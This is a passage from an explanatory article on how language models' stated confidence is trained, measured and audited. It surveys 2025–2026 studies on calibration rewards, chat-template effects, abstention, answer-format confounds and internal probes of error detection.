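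Hedging can change in the same way. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a list of hedging expressions, each with the distribution of confidence ratings that several language models gave it. A model then rewrites an answer to match the confidence of some target hedges while keeping the answer's meaning. "The fee is £20" might become "The fee is probably £20". An auditor who converts hedges to numbers would record a different *p* for the same *a*. Post-training could teach a model to make such changes itself.

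### Rewards for calibration

Developers can also train for calibration directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers and accurate stated confidence. One such method, RLCR, uses the reward

$$R = y - (p-y)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%, so the model should earn more by stating low confidence when an answer is doubtful.

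The difficulty is that the model learns only from the numbers it produces during training. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%. They then derived how strongly the calibration part of the reward changes the model's tendency to state each value:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

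Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states value *i*, $\eta_i$ is the score behind that probability, $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating the value and $J$ is the model's average expected reward. If a model states 20% only once in a thousand replies, the gradient on the score for 20% is a thousandth of $u_i - J$. A value the model rarely states therefore stays rare even when stating it would earn a higher reward.

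Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with RLCR. During training, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few confidence values per question. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

However, the reward did more than shift the average, since AUROC across eight mathematical test sets rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after. Other methods in the same comparison show the confound more clearly. C3RL, another calibration reward, lowered ECE on the mathematical sets from 0.344 to 0.281, but AUROC fell from 0.719 to 0.684. Fine-tuning on examples that covered the whole confidence range, without reinforcement learning, cut ECE on eight general question sets from 0.469 to 0.255. Accuracy barely moved, from 45.4% to 46.4%, and AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

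Using the same fine-tuning as preparation for reinforcement learning gave better results, lowering ECE and raising AUROC for all five reward methods on both groups of test sets. Much of the preparation trained the model to use more of the confidence scale, so a rise in AUROC may also come partly from how a model uses numbers. The choice of scale also affects AUROC. On the mathematical sets, a model trained with RLCR to state "low", "medium" or "high", which leaves many answers tied, reached an AUROC of 0.736, while one trained to state probabilities to two decimal places reached 0.818.

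### A failed experiment and its rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state low confidence on questions it tends to get wrong. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions but got only 57.2% right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance (AUROC 0.554). Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and converted the number of right answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The model was then fine-tuned to give its most common answer followed by the target.

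The preregistered plan used only questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target confidence of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. Under the decision rule fixed in advance, the experiment had failed and should stop.

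Cacioli then departed from the plan by removing the filter and training on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers, but with the targets shuffled between questions, reached only 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching the targets to the questions.

The rescued model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer. It was right 77.1% of the time when it stated 95% and 22.3% of the time when it stated 5%. Cacioli didn't calculate ECE, but these figures imply a value of about 0.18. Changing the two labels to 77% and 22% would bring it close to zero without affecting AUROC.

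Relabelling alone doesn't explain the improvement in ranking, but it isn't clear what the model gained. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so training changed the answers as well as the confidence, and the new answers may be easier to sort into right and wrong. Cacioli suggests a cleaner test, in which the model learns to repeat its original answer word for word and add a confidence figure. The result also comes from one model and one random seed.

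The targets reflect more than how often the model's sampled answers agree, because counting right answers requires an answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has perfect agreement, but its target here is 5%. The training could therefore have taught the model something new about which kinds of question it gets wrong, as well as how to report uncertainty it already had.

### The chat template

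An assistant model's input is normally formatted with a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's messages from the assistant's replies. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested how much this format contributes to overconfidence. They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, to six pairs of base and assistant models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured confidence using the probabilities the models assigned to the four answer letters, and calculated ECE over all four options.

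On average, ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the assistants without the template and 0.220 with it. The first increase reflects training, which also raised accuracy by 3.7 points. Adding the template caused the second increase without changing the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, the template raised ECE from 0.118 to 0.167, while accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 69.1%.

The template sometimes improves calibration. When the researchers asked the models for a percentage instead of reading the probabilities, the template lowered ECE from 0.649 to 0.513 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 0.214 to 0.414 for the 70B version. An auditor therefore can't correct for the template by subtracting a fixed amount.

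The researchers also showed each assistant the same answer either as its own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the assistant's own, depending on how they asked. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%, but the average total was 198% to 315% for answers presented as the assistant's own and 135% to 243% for those presented as the user's.

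OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points. Presenting answers as the user's also reduced ECE in the main experiment, by 10 to 26 points on average. A vendor could therefore improve a calibration score by changing how its software asks for confidence, without retraining the model.

### When repeated answers agree more

Sampling agreement may seem safer than stated confidence because it doesn't rely on a number the model gives. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied how training affects sampling agreement. They drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and treated the share in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer. They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions.

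Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would reduce the loss, so pretraining should remove the gap. The model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer. Reinforcement learning and preference training don't use this loss, so there is no similar reason to expect calibration from them.

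The researchers tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example replies, and a version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to favor replies that a judge preferred over ones the judge rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This result fits the explanation, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but it comes from only three models in one family.

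The comparison doesn't establish that all three versions had the same knowledge, but training can make a model's samples agree more often without adding knowledge. Suppose a model gives one answer in seven out of ten samples, and training makes it give that answer all ten times. Its most common answer is the same, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its measured confidence rises from 70% to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a similar explanation for overconfidence, in which preference training concentrates probability on one answer, leaving less for alternatives that might be correct.

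In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models stayed well calibrated whether they answered in a word or a full sentence, but became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through grade-school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. Step-by-step reasoning changes more than the style of a response, because it also lets the model do more computation before answering.

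### Which questions the model answers

Training a model to abstain changes the set of answers an auditor scores. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward designed to reduce false statements. Afterwards, the model declined 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But of all the questions, including those it declined, it answered only about 18% correctly, slightly less than before.

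Abstention can lower ECE even if confidence doesn't change. If this model had stated 90% for every answer, its ECE would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.50, because its accuracy on the questions it still answered was closer to 90%. It mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. An audit should give it credit for that, but shouldn't confuse it with better answers or more accurate confidence estimates.

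### Answer format and grading

Cacioli also tested the rescued model on MMLU, which was not part of its training. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, an increase that is implausibly large for a gain in general knowledge from 2,000 trivia questions. The original model wrote replies such as "Answer: C", while the trained model gave a lowercase letter followed by the text of the option. Cacioli used a different program to read each format. He suggests that the shorter format may have helped the model express what it already knew. Confidence training might also have led it to choose better answers.

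The control with shuffled targets had an accuracy of 56.1%, but Cacioli could extract answers from only 66 of its 498 replies, compared with 498 replies from the original model and 470 from the rescued model. With so many answers missing, the control can't separate the effect of format from the effect of better choices.

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) shows how much answer format can affect a score, although it measured accuracy, not calibration. The study examined a multilingual model before and after reinforcement learning. The model's score on the mathematics dataset MATH rose by 34.8 points with all 5,000 problems pooled. The share of replies with the final answer in a box, as the expected format requires, rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%.

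If *b* is the share of replies with a box, the overall score is

$$\text{score} = b\,q_{\text{boxed}} + (1-b)\,q_{\text{unboxed}}$$

where each *q* is the share of those replies that the grader marked right. Unboxed replies earned almost nothing, at 1.5% before training and 11.4% after. Raj and colleagues calculated that 95.2% of the gain was associated with the increase in boxing.

Some of that 95.2% of the gain may reflect better mathematical ability. A reply without a box might contain a right answer in the wrong format, or the model might have failed to solve the problem. Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed replies, so they can't say how much the model's mathematical ability improved. In a calibration audit, teaching a model the expected format could likewise make apparent overconfidence disappear.

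### When a change in style is a real improvement

Improving a model's answer style can help users, because style is part of what they receive. Suppose a bank customer double-checks any answer with confidence below 85%. The model labels 60 answers 90% confident, so the customer accepts them without checking, and 12 of them are wrong. After training changes those labels to 80%, the customer checks these answers too. Training has not added to the model's knowledge, but the customer has better information about when to rely on its answers.

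If the model states 68% every time, customers can no longer tell the 60 more reliable answers from the 40 less reliable ones. Whether abstention helps depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass, the original model scores 68 − 64 = 4 points, and the version that passes on 40 questions scores 48 − 24 = 24. With no penalty for wrong answers, the original model scores 68 and the version that passes scores 48.

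The reply is correct when the audit concerns the confidence that users see. If a bank gets better-calibrated percentages by changing the prompt, it has no reason to reject them just because the weights stayed the same. But the reply doesn't show that the model learned more. The improvement may also disappear if it depends on a particular template or wording that the vendor later changes.

### Checks that need only outputs

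Auditors can expose part of the confound without looking inside the model, most simply by reporting AUROC and resolution beside ECE. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), a Llama model's stated confidence and the probability it gave to its answer being true had similar ECEs (0.170 and 0.161) but different AUROCs (0.510 and 0.673).

AUROC can't distinguish relabelling from no change, because relabelling preserves the ranking. To tell them apart, an auditor can recalibrate both versions of the model on one set of questions and compare their Brier scores on another. In the example, recalibrating the original model lowers its Brier score from 0.206 to 0.196, which matches the version that states 80% and 50%, so a simple correction to the numbers achieves as much as retraining did.

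To check the effect of prompt format, the auditor should also test the old and new versions with the same set of prompts, including different confidence scales and answers attributed to the user. If the improvement appears with only one prompt, it probably depends on style. An improvement across all of them is stronger evidence that more than style changed, though training could have changed the model's style on every prompt. People should also check any replies that the automatic grader can't read.

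For abstention, the auditor can compare models at the same coverage, the share of questions they answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separates the benefit of answering better from that of choosing better questions to skip. If a model originally gets a share $r_0$ of all questions wrong and later answers a share *c* of them, its error rate on those answers is

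$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers the model corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions it still answers. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of skipped questions that it originally got wrong. In the hundred-answer example, $r_0$ is 0.32, *c* is 0.6, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.5. The formula gives an error rate of 0.20, which matches the 80% accuracy in the table. Because $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero, none of the improvement came from better answers.

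The paper applies this method to Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions. It compares a version trained to abstain, using a method called TruthRL, with selective answering, in which a separate rule decides which answers to withhold. When both answered 72.7% of the questions, a stronger form of selective answering chose what to skip as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL still made fewer errors because training had also improved its answers.

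If a model gives a confidence score for each solution, an auditor can also vary the coverage, or the share of questions answered. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), accepting only solutions above a confidence threshold raised accuracy on those solutions by 10 points. The share of all questions with an accepted right answer fell by 5 points, and the model still answered over 80% of all questions. Publishing the accuracy on accepted solutions and the share of all questions with an accepted right answer at several thresholds lets readers see how many right answers are lost as accuracy rises.

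Even after these checks, a better AUROC can have two explanations. The model may have gained information about its errors, or it may have begun to report information it already had. In Cacioli's experiment, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.774 after training, but a probe on the original model's activations reached 0.805 on the same questions. The two models gave different answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the probe shows that information about errors was present before the model learned to state it.

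## What do models represent internally about their own errors?

A good score like that of Cacioli's probe doesn't show what kind of information the probe uses. The activations might only repeat the token probabilities, or they might hold the result of a separate check on the finished answer. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested these possibilities in several papers, mainly on the company's Gemma models. They started from a distinction neuroscientists use to study how people and animals judge their own decisions.

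### First-order and second-order confidence

In a first-order model of confidence, the same signal selects an answer and sets the confidence in it. For a language model, that signal would be token probability. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 and "Canberra" 0.45. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, it answers "Sydney". Any confidence based on the same probabilities will also be higher for Sydney, so it can't lead the model to switch to the right answer.

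A second-order model also evaluates the finished answer, using partly different information. This evaluation might favour Canberra even though generation favoured Sydney. Kumaran and colleagues compare the two processes to recall and recognition. People who can't recall a name can often still recognise that their guess is wrong. A transformer could do something similar, because positions after the answer can draw on the whole question and answer together.

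The argument against first-order confidence applies most strictly to a choice between two options, where the chosen one always has at least half the probability. On an open question, the most probable answer might have a probability of only 0.3. If that probability is calibrated, the answer is probably wrong, and token probability alone can flag it. Researchers also disagree on how to interpret the scores behind these probabilities. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the scores behave like an ideal decision-maker's confidence or are only a rough heuristic.

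To show that a model evaluates its answer a second time, researchers have to find another signal that predicts the model's judgement of that answer better than token probability does.

### Answering, verifying and correcting

Kumaran and colleagues ran a three-step test on Gemma 3 27B, using 7,227 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and greedy decoding throughout. The model first gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A second prompt showed it the question and its answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to verify the answer with Y or N. A third prompt repeated the second, added the model's verdict, and asked what the model believed the correct answer was. GPT-4o graded both answers. Its grades agreed with exact string matching on 93.2% of first answers and 83.8% of second answers, which were often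 long and discursive.

The model endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, compared with 27% of those it had endorsed. About a third of the wrong answers it changed became right. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

The researchers fitted linear probes to the activations at the line break after the answer. A position in a transformer can draw only on earlier text, so these activations can't reflect the verification instruction, which comes later. The table gives AUROC on held-out answers for probes at layer 30 of 62.

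| What the probe predicts | Answers | Stated confidence | Best baseline without activations | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.657 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 856 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

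The probe figures use only the activations. Adding the baseline measures to the probe slightly lowered its scores for the verdict, to 0.983 on all answers and 0.948 on wrong ones. The baseline of 0.908 combines token probability, stated confidence and the grade of the first answer. An auditor can't get that grade from the model's outputs. Every wrong answer has the same grade, so the grade can't help predict the verdict in the second row, where the baseline falls to 0.715.

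The paper also gives an AUROC of 0.892 for the probe on wrong answers at the same layer and position, without explaining why this differs from 0.958. The lower figure may come from a probe fitted to all answers and the higher one from a probe fitted only to wrong answers. Both are far above the baseline.

Among wrong answers, token probability predicted the verdict at close to chance (0.530), while stated confidence reached 0.703. This difference is the main behavioural evidence against a purely first-order account. Simple features of the text don't explain the probe's success, since a classifier that used word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer reached only 0.564.

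The verdict probe might instead have measured how reliably the model answered questions on each topic. To test this, the researchers sampled 20 answers per question and calculated the fraction that were correct. A probe for this fraction found a direction in the activations almost unrelated to the verdict probe's. The verdict probe also improved predictions of whether the model would change its answer, even after the researchers added the estimated fraction to the baseline.

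The activations contained some information missing from the model's verdict. Among wrong answers the model had endorsed, a probe on the activations predicted which ones the model would later change (AUROC 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the baseline).

Predicting successful corrections was much harder, and the probe's AUROC was only 0.614. The AUROC rose to between 0.813 and 0.859 when the researchers replaced the model's answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4o and attributed them to "the candidate". But the model had already answered most of those questions correctly, so predicting a successful correction largely meant predicting whether the model knew the answer.

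The model also endorsed wrong replacement answers more often when they were more plausible. It endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones.

### Patching and ablation

To test whether the verdict depends on the activations at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues intervened in the model's computation on 1,000 questions.

They measured error detection with $d'$, a statistic from signal detection theory:

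$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of right answers the model endorses, *F* is the share of wrong answers it endorses, and *z* converts each share to the matching point on a standard normal curve. If the model endorses right and wrong answers at the same rate, $d'$ is zero.

Activation patching tests whether one position carries enough information to support a behaviour. The researchers first ran the verification prompt normally and saved the activations. They then ran it again with the answer's tokens replaced by averages from other questions, so the model could no longer tell which answer it was checking. This cut $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Finally, they repeated the corrupted run but restored the saved activation at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 30 brought $d'$ back to 0.89, so the share of error detection recovered was

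$$\frac{0.89 - 0.09}{1.17 - 0.09} \approx 0.74$$

Ablation tests whether the model relies on the activation at a given position. The researchers kept the prompt the same but replaced the activation at one position with an average over 200 other cases, which removes whatever was specific to the current answer.

| Position | Error detection recovered by patching | Effect of ablating it alone |
|---|---|---|
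| Last token of the answer | About 100% (layer 15) | $d'$ falls to −0.21 (layer 22) |
| Line break after the answer | About 74% (layer 30) | No detectable change |
| Token after the line break | None | None |
| Last token of the prompt | About 107% (layer 35) | $d'$ falls to 0 (layers 40 to 60) |

The line break carries enough information to restore most of the model's error detection, but the model can still detect errors without it. This is probably because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At layer 27, ablating that answer token alone left $d'$ at 0.82, while ablating it and the line break together left $d'$ at 0.31.

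Probes could also predict the verdict from the token after the line break, where neither patching nor ablation had any effect. An auditor could still use a probe there to predict the verdict, but couldn't claim that the model relies on the information the probe detects.

### Another model and another task

The researchers repeated the study on Qwen 2.5 7B with 3,500 trivia questions. This smaller model endorsed 95.0% of its right answers and 50.4% of its wrong ones. The probe predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.961 on all answers (baseline 0.860) and 0.917 on wrong answers (baseline 0.646). Patching the line break recovered about 70% of the error detection lost to corruption, and ablating only the line break again had no effect.

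Gemma was also tested on MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The analysis covered only the 3,395 "neutral" cases, because the model rarely changed its answer on the others. Gemma's verdicts were poor. It endorsed 54.7% of right answers and 33.9% of wrong ones. The probe still predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.534 for stated confidence, so a probe can predict a verdict well even when the verdict is unreliable.

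A probe trained on MNLI predicted verdicts on the trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.934, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on MNLI. So an auditor can't assume that a probe trained on one kind of question will work on another.

### Where stated confidence comes from

The choice of the line break came from an earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), which compared two explanations of stated confidence. A model might work out its confidence only when prompted for it, or it might evaluate its answer automatically, store the result and retrieve it later.

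One test used steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The researchers found the direction by subtracting the average activation for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it while Gemma 3 27B processed a new question. Steering at the line break changed stated confidence most at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the colon just before the model states its confidence had the most effect at layers 30 to 35. This order is consistent with the model storing a result at the line break and retrieving it later.

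Steering changed the model's stated confidence at other positions, but not at the position that produces the first token of the answer. This suggests that stated confidence is not just a readout of the signal that determined the answer.

The activation at the line break might have held only the content of the answer, which could affect confidence indirectly. To test this, the researchers took the activation from a low-confidence answer and inserted it while the model processed a different question that it had answered with high confidence. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swapping activations between two high-confidence answers didn't have this effect.

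They also cut the links through which one position draws information from another. With a short prompt, cutting the link from the final colon to the line break changed the confidence figure in about 21% of cases. Cutting the colon's links to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than cutting a control link did. With a longer prompt, cutting the colon's link to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens in between.

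Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The result shows that stated confidence isn't just token probability in another form, but it doesn't show that the activations are better than token probability at predicting whether an answer is correct.

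### The verdict and the truth

The same distinction limits what an auditor can conclude from the study of verification. Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and rejected 32% of its wrong ones. A probe that predicted these verdicts perfectly but carried no other information would therefore have an AUROC for correctness of (0.98 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.65, lower than the 0.74 that stated confidence reached on the same questions.

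The actual probe gives a graded score, so it could do better than this. Its score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the model's verdict but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the activations hold more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. Their main result supports a narrower claim about the model's later verdict, because they didn't train a probe to predict whether the first answer was right.

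In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight model configurations answer questions, rate their confidence and then decide whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. Four of the configurations reasoned before answering. Stated confidence predicted the decision to abstain better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC across 46 comparisons. Token probability did not predict either one reliably better than the other.

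That gap could arise simply because a model uses its confidence to decide when to abstain. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%, stated confidence will predict abstention perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

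This test assumes that token probability is a good measure of the evidence for an answer. That assumption is weaker for reasoning models, whose stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons.

For Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran also trained probes at the position just after the answer, using 2,000 four-option questions adapted from SimpleQA. A probe for the later decision to abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 above the best combination of stated confidence and token probability. A probe for correctness reached about 0.66, roughly the same as that combination. Activations at this position therefore helped a lot in predicting whether the model would abstain, but added almost nothing to predictions of whether its answer was correct. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern.

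Steering gave some evidence that this signal affects whether the model abstains. In Gemma 4, Kumaran took the direction associated with stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probability. Pushing activations towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often.

The correctness result comes from linear probes at one position, tested on deliberately difficult questions. Probes of other kinds, or at other positions or layers, might do better, as Cacioli's did on easier trivia with a smaller model.

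### Accuracy and confidence in different directions

If a model's stated confidence follows something other than correctness, the two might be represented in different parts of the activations. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for separate directions in open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their four datasets covered mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions.

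The researchers used one prompt that asked only for an answer and another that asked only how confident the model was of answering correctly. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured accuracy as the share that were right. They then fitted one linear probe to predict accuracy from activations under the answer-only prompt, and another to predict stated confidence from activations under the confidence-only prompt. On test questions for the Qwen base model, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

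To compare the two probes, Miao and Ungar computed the cosine of the angle between their weight lists:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, −1 means they are opposite and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The researchers conclude that the models encode information about their accuracy but don't use it when stating their confidence.

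A cosine near zero does not by itself show that two probes measure different things. The Qwen model's activations contain 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Two probes at right angles can also give closely related scores. If one probe uses only the first number in the activations, the other uses only the second, and the two numbers are always equal, the scores will be identical although the cosine is zero. An auditor should therefore report the correlation between the two scores as well as the cosine between the directions.

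The relationship also depended on the prompt. The researchers computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were partly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it answered and rated its confidence in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Steering confidence under the combined prompt also reduced accuracy.

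Under the confidence-only prompt, steering with a direction taken from the Llama base model lowered the assistant version's average stated confidence from 87.8% to 11.4%, or raised it to 95.8%, without changing its weights. Post-training could plausibly produce a similar shift.

The accuracy probe uses the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written an answer. It therefore predicts how often the model will get a question right, but can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one when the model gives both to the same question. Whether probes like this give calibrated probabilities is a separate question.

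### Planted errors

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied errors in the middle of a calculation. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made corrupted versions in which an earlier step, presented as the model's own work, had a wrong result. Some errors multiplied the correct result by ten (480 instead of 48), while others added one to it or used the wrong operation. They tested five Qwen and Llama variants with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of which reasoned at length before answering.

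Linear probes separated corrupted from clean calculations with an AUROC above 0.98 in every variant. No token-probability measure that the paper reports exceeded 0.70. Stated confidence took only two values, and the error rates at those values were indistinguishable.

The researchers then tested whether the same probes could predict which corrupted calculations would end in a wrong answer, and the probes' AUROC fell to nearly 0.5. If a probe gives a score of about 0.99 to all of 100 corrupted calculations, and the model recovers in 40 of them, the probe has detected every planted error but can't distinguish the 40 recoveries from the 60 failures. Goel and colleagues had predicted that a signal lasting several steps would indicate failure, and this was wrong too.

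The probes may partly respond to features of the planted numbers, such as their size or units, because the clean and corrupted versions differ in their text. Two controls make this less likely to explain the whole result. Detection remained strong on problems absent from training and carried over to kinds of error the probe had not seen. However, a planted error is different from one the model makes itself, and an auditor could find the planted errors here without a probe by redoing the arithmetic.

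Acting on the probe's warnings had mixed results. When the probe flagged an error, one method generated several continuations and kept the one whose activations least resembled those of a corrupted calculation. On Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four wrong final answers and made no right answers wrong. Telling the models to recheck their work made right answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones.

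## Are internal estimates better calibrated than what the model says, and whose calibration is that?

Sarfati and colleagues used graded forecasts to train probes on a model's activations to predict whether its forecasts were right. The probes had a much lower ECE than the model's stated probabilities, which were scored without any correction. The lower ECE could therefore come from the activations, the grades, or both.

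### A probe on a forecasting model

The main test used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis trained from Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. The questions came from OpenForesight, a dataset that *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) introduced, and the test set covers May to August 2025. One question is which stadium will host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. Most prompts include summaries of five news articles. The model is asked to reason, give a short answer and state a probability, and is told that it will be scored with a version of the Brier score.

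The model was still overconfident. In one set of runs, about 37% of its forecasts were right, while its stated confidence averaged about 50%. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, cut the agreement between repeated forecasts from 66% to 30% but barely changed the stated confidence.

A probe needs a fixed number of inputs, but a forecast can involve thousands of tokens, each with its own activations. Pooling combines these into one set of numbers, most simply by averaging each activation over all the tokens (mean pooling). Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* explains that this average loses information about which features occur together. Suppose a text has two tokens, and each of two features is 1 at one token and 0 at the other. Both features average 0.5 whether they appear at the same token or at different ones. The average of their product distinguishes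 the two cases, because it is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second.

Covariance pooling keeps these average products:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR)$$

*X* has one row of activations for each of *N* tokens, and the probe learns the matrices *L* and *R*. In this study, *L* and *R* each reduced a row to 64 numbers, so *M* has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The probe takes a weighted sum of these entries and converts it to a probability.

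Sarfati and colleagues compared three kinds of pooling at all 36 layers and at seven points in the reasoning. They chose covariance pooling at layer 21, at a point near the end of the reasoning. On 3,020 test forecasts, the resulting probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The probe ranked right forecasts above wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758 respectively.

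The researchers compared 756 probes on the same 3,020 forecasts they used for the main result, which may make the chosen probe look slightly better than it is. They work at Goodfire, which developed covariance pooling, and Eternis, which built the forecaster. Goodfire's automated research platform ran the experiments, and the researchers reviewed them. None of this shows that the result is wrong, but an auditor should want an independent team to repeat it.

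### Where the probe's calibration comes from

Much of the probe's low ECE may come from the way it was fitted. A probe learns by reducing the penalty described earlier. If *b* is the constant in the probe's formula, the average penalty changes with *b* as follows:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)$$

At the minimum this is zero, so the probe's average confidence equals the model's accuracy on the training answers. If training stops earlier, the two are only approximately equal. If the activations contained nothing useful, the best probe would assign the average accuracy to every answer, like the row of 68s in the earlier table, and its ECE on similar questions would be near zero.

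Calibration also depends on the type of probe. Attention probes, which average the activations using learned weights, ranked forecasts well but stayed overconfident. They used the same forecasting model as the covariance probes, so the difference in calibration came from the probes.

A much simpler tool, a lookup table fitted to graded forecasts, could also have removed much of the error without using activations. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time, so the table would replace 0.93 with about 0.70 and 0.75 with about 0.44.

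Correcting only the most confident forecasts would noticeably reduce calibration error. In runs of the same model at four temperatures, expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.107 and 0.126. About 22% of forecasts had a stated confidence above 0.9, and about 72% of these were right. Their average stated confidence was thus at least 18 points higher than their accuracy, which contributed at least 0.22 × 0.18 ≈ 0.04 to ECE.

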